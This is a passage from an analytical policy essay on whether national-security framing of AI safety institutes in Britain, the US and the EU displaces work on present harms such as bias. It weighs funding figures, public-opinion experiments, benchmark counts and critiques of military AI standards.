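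In its announcement, the government named no regulator to take over AISI's responsibility for bias and set aside no money for one. Birtwistle said it was unclear whether there was still a plan. The reply shows that other bodies have the legal duty, but when the government narrowed AISI's remit, it didn't address whether they have the means to carry out that duty.

AISI's experience suggests that getting access to models could be a serious obstacle. It gets models early only because developers agree to provide them. In September 2026 it disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. By October it was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An equality regulator without such agreements would have even less chance of examining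 a model directly.

### The American renaming

On 3 June 2025, the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security". He wanted the centre to evaluate models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess foreign AI systems, and work with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. He also wanted it to help American companies innovate and to oppose "burdensome" regulation abroad.

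The displacement argument does not fit this change well. Lutnick kept biological and cyber testing but presented the change mainly as a victory for innovation over regulation. Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, described it as a turn away from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability, towards speed and global competitiveness. On that reading, the change was a loss both for people worried about distant catastrophes and for people worried about present harms.

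CAISI's later history supports him, although it did keep testing models. Edwards's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reported that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models whose developers had reduced or removed the safeguards, and had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed some testing in classified settings. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a centre with strong technical staff and little influence. The White House removed CAISI's new head in April after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

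By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent leader. Two former officials said that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. People worried only about bioweapons would have as much reason to object to unpublished tests as people worried about bias.

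The centre has also done some work on faulty decisions. In March 2026 it agreed to help federal agencies measure how well AI tools perform in their offices, including their reliability and security (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). This overlaps with the critics' concerns but doesn't cover discrimination, because a tool that is reliable on average can still treat one group worse than another.

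### What European rules ask model developers to look for

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can comply, and developers who sign and follow it are presumed to meet the parts of the law it covers.

During negotiations over the code, people disagreed over whether the definition of systemic risk should focus mainly on extreme dangers or give equal weight to other risks, such as those to fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the outcome a compromise. An appendix to the code includes fundamental rights among five broad types of risk, but the code's list of specified systemic risks makes almost no reference to these rights. Its four entries are CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

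The AI Act regulates high-risk uses, such as recruitment, in separate provisions, so the short list doesn't put discrimination outside the law. But those provisions apply mainly to whoever supplies or uses the recruitment system, so the developer of the underlying model has less reason to test it for bias before hundreds of other companies build on it.

### Money and staff

The British government is spending more on AI security. In October 2026 it announced an extra £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI's first grant fund under its new name offered researchers up to £200,000 each to protect critical industries, prevent misuse and keep capable systems under control, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on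 AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

The American centre gets $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts that at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Either way, the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, spends far less than Britain on testing them, so a national-security framing doesn't guarantee much money even for security testing.

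None of these sums shows that anyone took money from work on bias. Suppose a government spends £10 million on bias and £20 million on AI security, then raises the security budget to £140 million. The share spent on bias falls from a third of the total to under 7%, though the amount is unchanged. A critic could fairly say that the government's priorities have changed, but not that the new money came at the expense of work on bias. To show that, the critic would need the bias budget before and after the increase, and an estimate of what it would have been without the increase.

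Private funding for work on AI's current harms continued, at least initially. In November 2023, a few months after warnings that AI could cause human extinction made headlines, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work. That pledge came too soon after the warnings to show whether funding gradually declined later.

Research on present harms may lose staff to national-security work more easily than it loses funding. Few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and a security institute with a large budget could hire researchers who would otherwise have studied discrimination. A government can add funding quickly, but training more evaluators takes years. This kind of displacement is plausible, though there is no good count of how many researchers have moved.

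### How far severity justifies the priority

Defenders of the security focus can argue that the worst outcomes should come first. If an AI-assisted biological attack that would kill a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, which would justify a large budget.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion depends on the probability. At 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. Nobody can confidently say which probability is closer to the truth, as the risk models and the short record of attacks have shown. An unlikely disaster is worth taking seriously if it would be severe, but its severity can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

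Even on the higher figure, severity doesn't justify spending nothing on other harms, because spending should depend on how much good the next million pounds would do. The first million spent on checking welfare systems for bias might uncover obvious errors affecting thousands of families, while a security institute that already has £100 million might use another million to run a test slightly more often. The two are hard to compare because bias checks prevent wrongful loss of income and security tests prevent deaths, but governments make such comparisons in every budget. Severity therefore supports giving catastrophic attacks a larger share of funding, but it is a poor reason for removing another harm from an institute's remit.

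### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested directly whether such narratives displace public attention. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They assigned participants to see five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

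Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be. If talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about existential risk should have rated these harms lower than the control group did.

On the whole, reading about existential risk didn't lower people's ratings of AI's immediate harms. It made them think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, it also raised their ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. The third experiment found a smaller rise, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In every group in that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

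In the second experiment, however, which had 3,000 participants, reading about existential risk lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed significance after the same adjustment. In the third experiment, 4,800 participants each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random, and the rating rose by a non-significant 0.11 points. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably due to chance, or at least doesn't support a general claim.

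These experiments are good evidence against a simple form of distraction, in which reading about one danger makes people forget another. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites them and argues that concern about one AI risk tends to accompany concern about others, which fits the results. Campaigns about extinction may even compete poorly for attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such campaigns haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for campaigning, communications and policy organisations, so they have practical experience of the question but also a stake in the answer.

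The experiments have two important gaps as evidence for the argument about national security. First, Hoes and Gilardi describe the existential-risk narrative as one in which AI systems escape human control. Talk of terrorists and hostile states is a different narrative and might affect people differently, for example by making them more willing to accept surveillance. Second, the results they report are ratings, which let a person call everything serious, while an official with 50 staff has to choose what they will work on.

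*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly distinguishes effects on individuals from effects on institutions. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. It concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

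### Two counts of what evaluators test

Reuel and colleagues examined what 186 reports issued by developers at release, and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, said about the social effects of AI models. They scored each report from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test) on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data.

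Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The method probably explains part of the gap, because the researchers searched for outside studies on each subject but gave a developer zero on every subject it left out. The trend over time is more relevant to displacement. For bias, developers averaged 1.5 in the first quarter of 2023, 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the next quarter. Each of these quarters includes only 4 to 22 models, so the later rise could mean that companies that disclose more happened to release models that summer.

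The developers' explanations for this decline have little to do with bioweapons or hacking, although the decline itself seems to match what the critics describe. One developer said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the political climate led the company to play it down. The same person said that tests often go ahead only if they help sell the product or affect business figures, or "if regulation forces us". Another said companies avoided reporting environmental impacts because they didn't want to look bad. Several mentioned a lack of good tests. Politics and commercial pressure can explain much of the decline even if security testing played no part, though ten interviews may have missed other reasons.

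The study can't show whether security testing displaces work on present harms, because it has no matching count of biological and cyber tests. Reuel and colleagues left out joint reports with organisations such as AISI and METR because those reports covered subjects outside the study's scope. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have policies on catastrophic misuse, and they ranked first, third, fourth and fifth for detail on bias among the 16 developers compared. This suggests that a company need not choose between the two. But these are rich companies that can afford both, and Meta, Google and Anthropic had all become less forthcoming over time. A better study would check whether each company's reporting on bias fell as its security testing grew.

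A second count seems to point in the opposite direction. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, by the abilities and tendencies listed in the European code. An AI model did the sorting, after the researchers checked its judgement against human experts on about 600 questions. They found 56,249 questions relevant to discriminatory bias, 31 to offensive cyber ability and 17 to CBRN weapons. Bias had more than 1,100 times as many questions as the two catastrophic dangers combined, and Prandi and colleagues conclude that evaluators neglect the dangerous abilities.

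The ratio is much less impressive than it looks. One benchmark, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), supplied 96.4% of the bias questions, and without it only about 2,000 would remain. Of the five large developers whose documents the researchers reviewed, only OpenAI and Anthropic reported using BBQ. The same two reported using tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but the researchers left these out of their six benchmarks. They also left out companies' in-house tests, which account for most biological and cyber evaluation.

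The number of questions also does not measure effort. BBQ has thousands of times more questions than the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had tasks, but a model can work through all of BBQ without human help, while the trial needed 153 people and eight weeks to study five tasks.

Both counts can be right, because there are many public tests for bias but developers have become less inclined to publish their models' results on them. Prandi and colleagues disprove the claim that nobody has built tests for present harms, but they don't show that developers give those harms much weight when deciding whether to release a model. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which builds on their method, lets readers see which benchmarks each score is based on and change the assumptions, which would make it easier to notice when one large benchmark dominates the result.

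### Whether the framing lowers standards for military AI

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the AI industry's idea of safety, combined with talk of an arms race with China, weakens the standards that military and other critical systems must meet. They say this speeds up the adoption of unreliable AI, which would harm national security itself. This criticism would matter even if work on bias had lost no funding.

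Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, helped found modern risk analysis. He distinguished between risk tolerance, how much risk a society or person will accept, and a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and the public's representatives should decide how much is acceptable. He suggested that nuclear power should expose people to no more than about the same danger as everyday life, or about 100 deaths a year per million people.

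Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now both estimate the danger and choose the threshold. The companies' frontier safety policies usually define that threshold without a number, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do.

Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse the industry of "safety revisionism", meaning that it takes established engineering terms and weakens their meanings. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It starts from a threshold that has already been set. They say Google DeepMind instead uses the safety case as a source of targets and counts it among its protective measures. An official who sees the term may assume that the company has met the engineering standard.

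Engineers rate protective systems by safety integrity level. At the lowest level, a system may fail on between 1% and 10% of the occasions when it is needed, and at the highest, on between 0.001% and 0.01%. OpenAI's Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, so if its refusals were the only protection, they would barely meet the lowest level. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's testers chose requests that were meant to get through, and the company has other protections. But it shows that a result that counts as a large improvement in AI can fall far short of what engineers expect of a critical system.

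Starr's distinction between societal and individual risk also helps explain the wider dispute. Societal risk, as engineers now use the term, is the chance of an event that kills many people at once, and individual risk is the yearly chance that a given person will die. Starr observed that military organisations and autocratic governments give too much weight to societal risk, while democracies use both. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident measures societal risk. A faulty medical system that killed one patient in each of 200 hospitals would raise individual risk without causing any single incident that large.

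Khlaaf and Myers West have good evidence that AI companies use engineering terms loosely and set their own limits. Their evidence that catastrophic misuse evaluations led to military adoption is weaker. They cite Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to work out how to evaluate frontier models for military use. The task force adopted the industry's approach of testing general capabilities, and ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid" experimentation. This shows that the department moved quickly with weak tests, but not that catastrophic misuse evaluations caused it to. Competition with China, commercial lobbying and commanders' enthusiasm could have had the same effect without those evaluations.

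Misuse evaluations also don't show whether a model is reliable enough for military use. Testing whether a model can help a novice grow a virus doesn't show whether it will mistake a school bus for an army truck. This is consistent with Khlaaf and Myers West's argument that engineers can judge safety only for a specific use. They compare general testing of AI models to certifying a "generic" vehicle without knowing whether it will fly. The danger arises if officials treat the result of a misuse evaluation as evidence about a model's reliability in military use.

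Closer ties between testers and defence departments could make that mistake more or less likely. AISI's defence partners could give it the information it needs to test a model for a particular military task, but they could also want the model in service quickly and press for a favourable result. In her statement on AISI, Khlaaf called for independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships. The American centre would struggle to meet that condition, because Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to promote American AI as well as test it.
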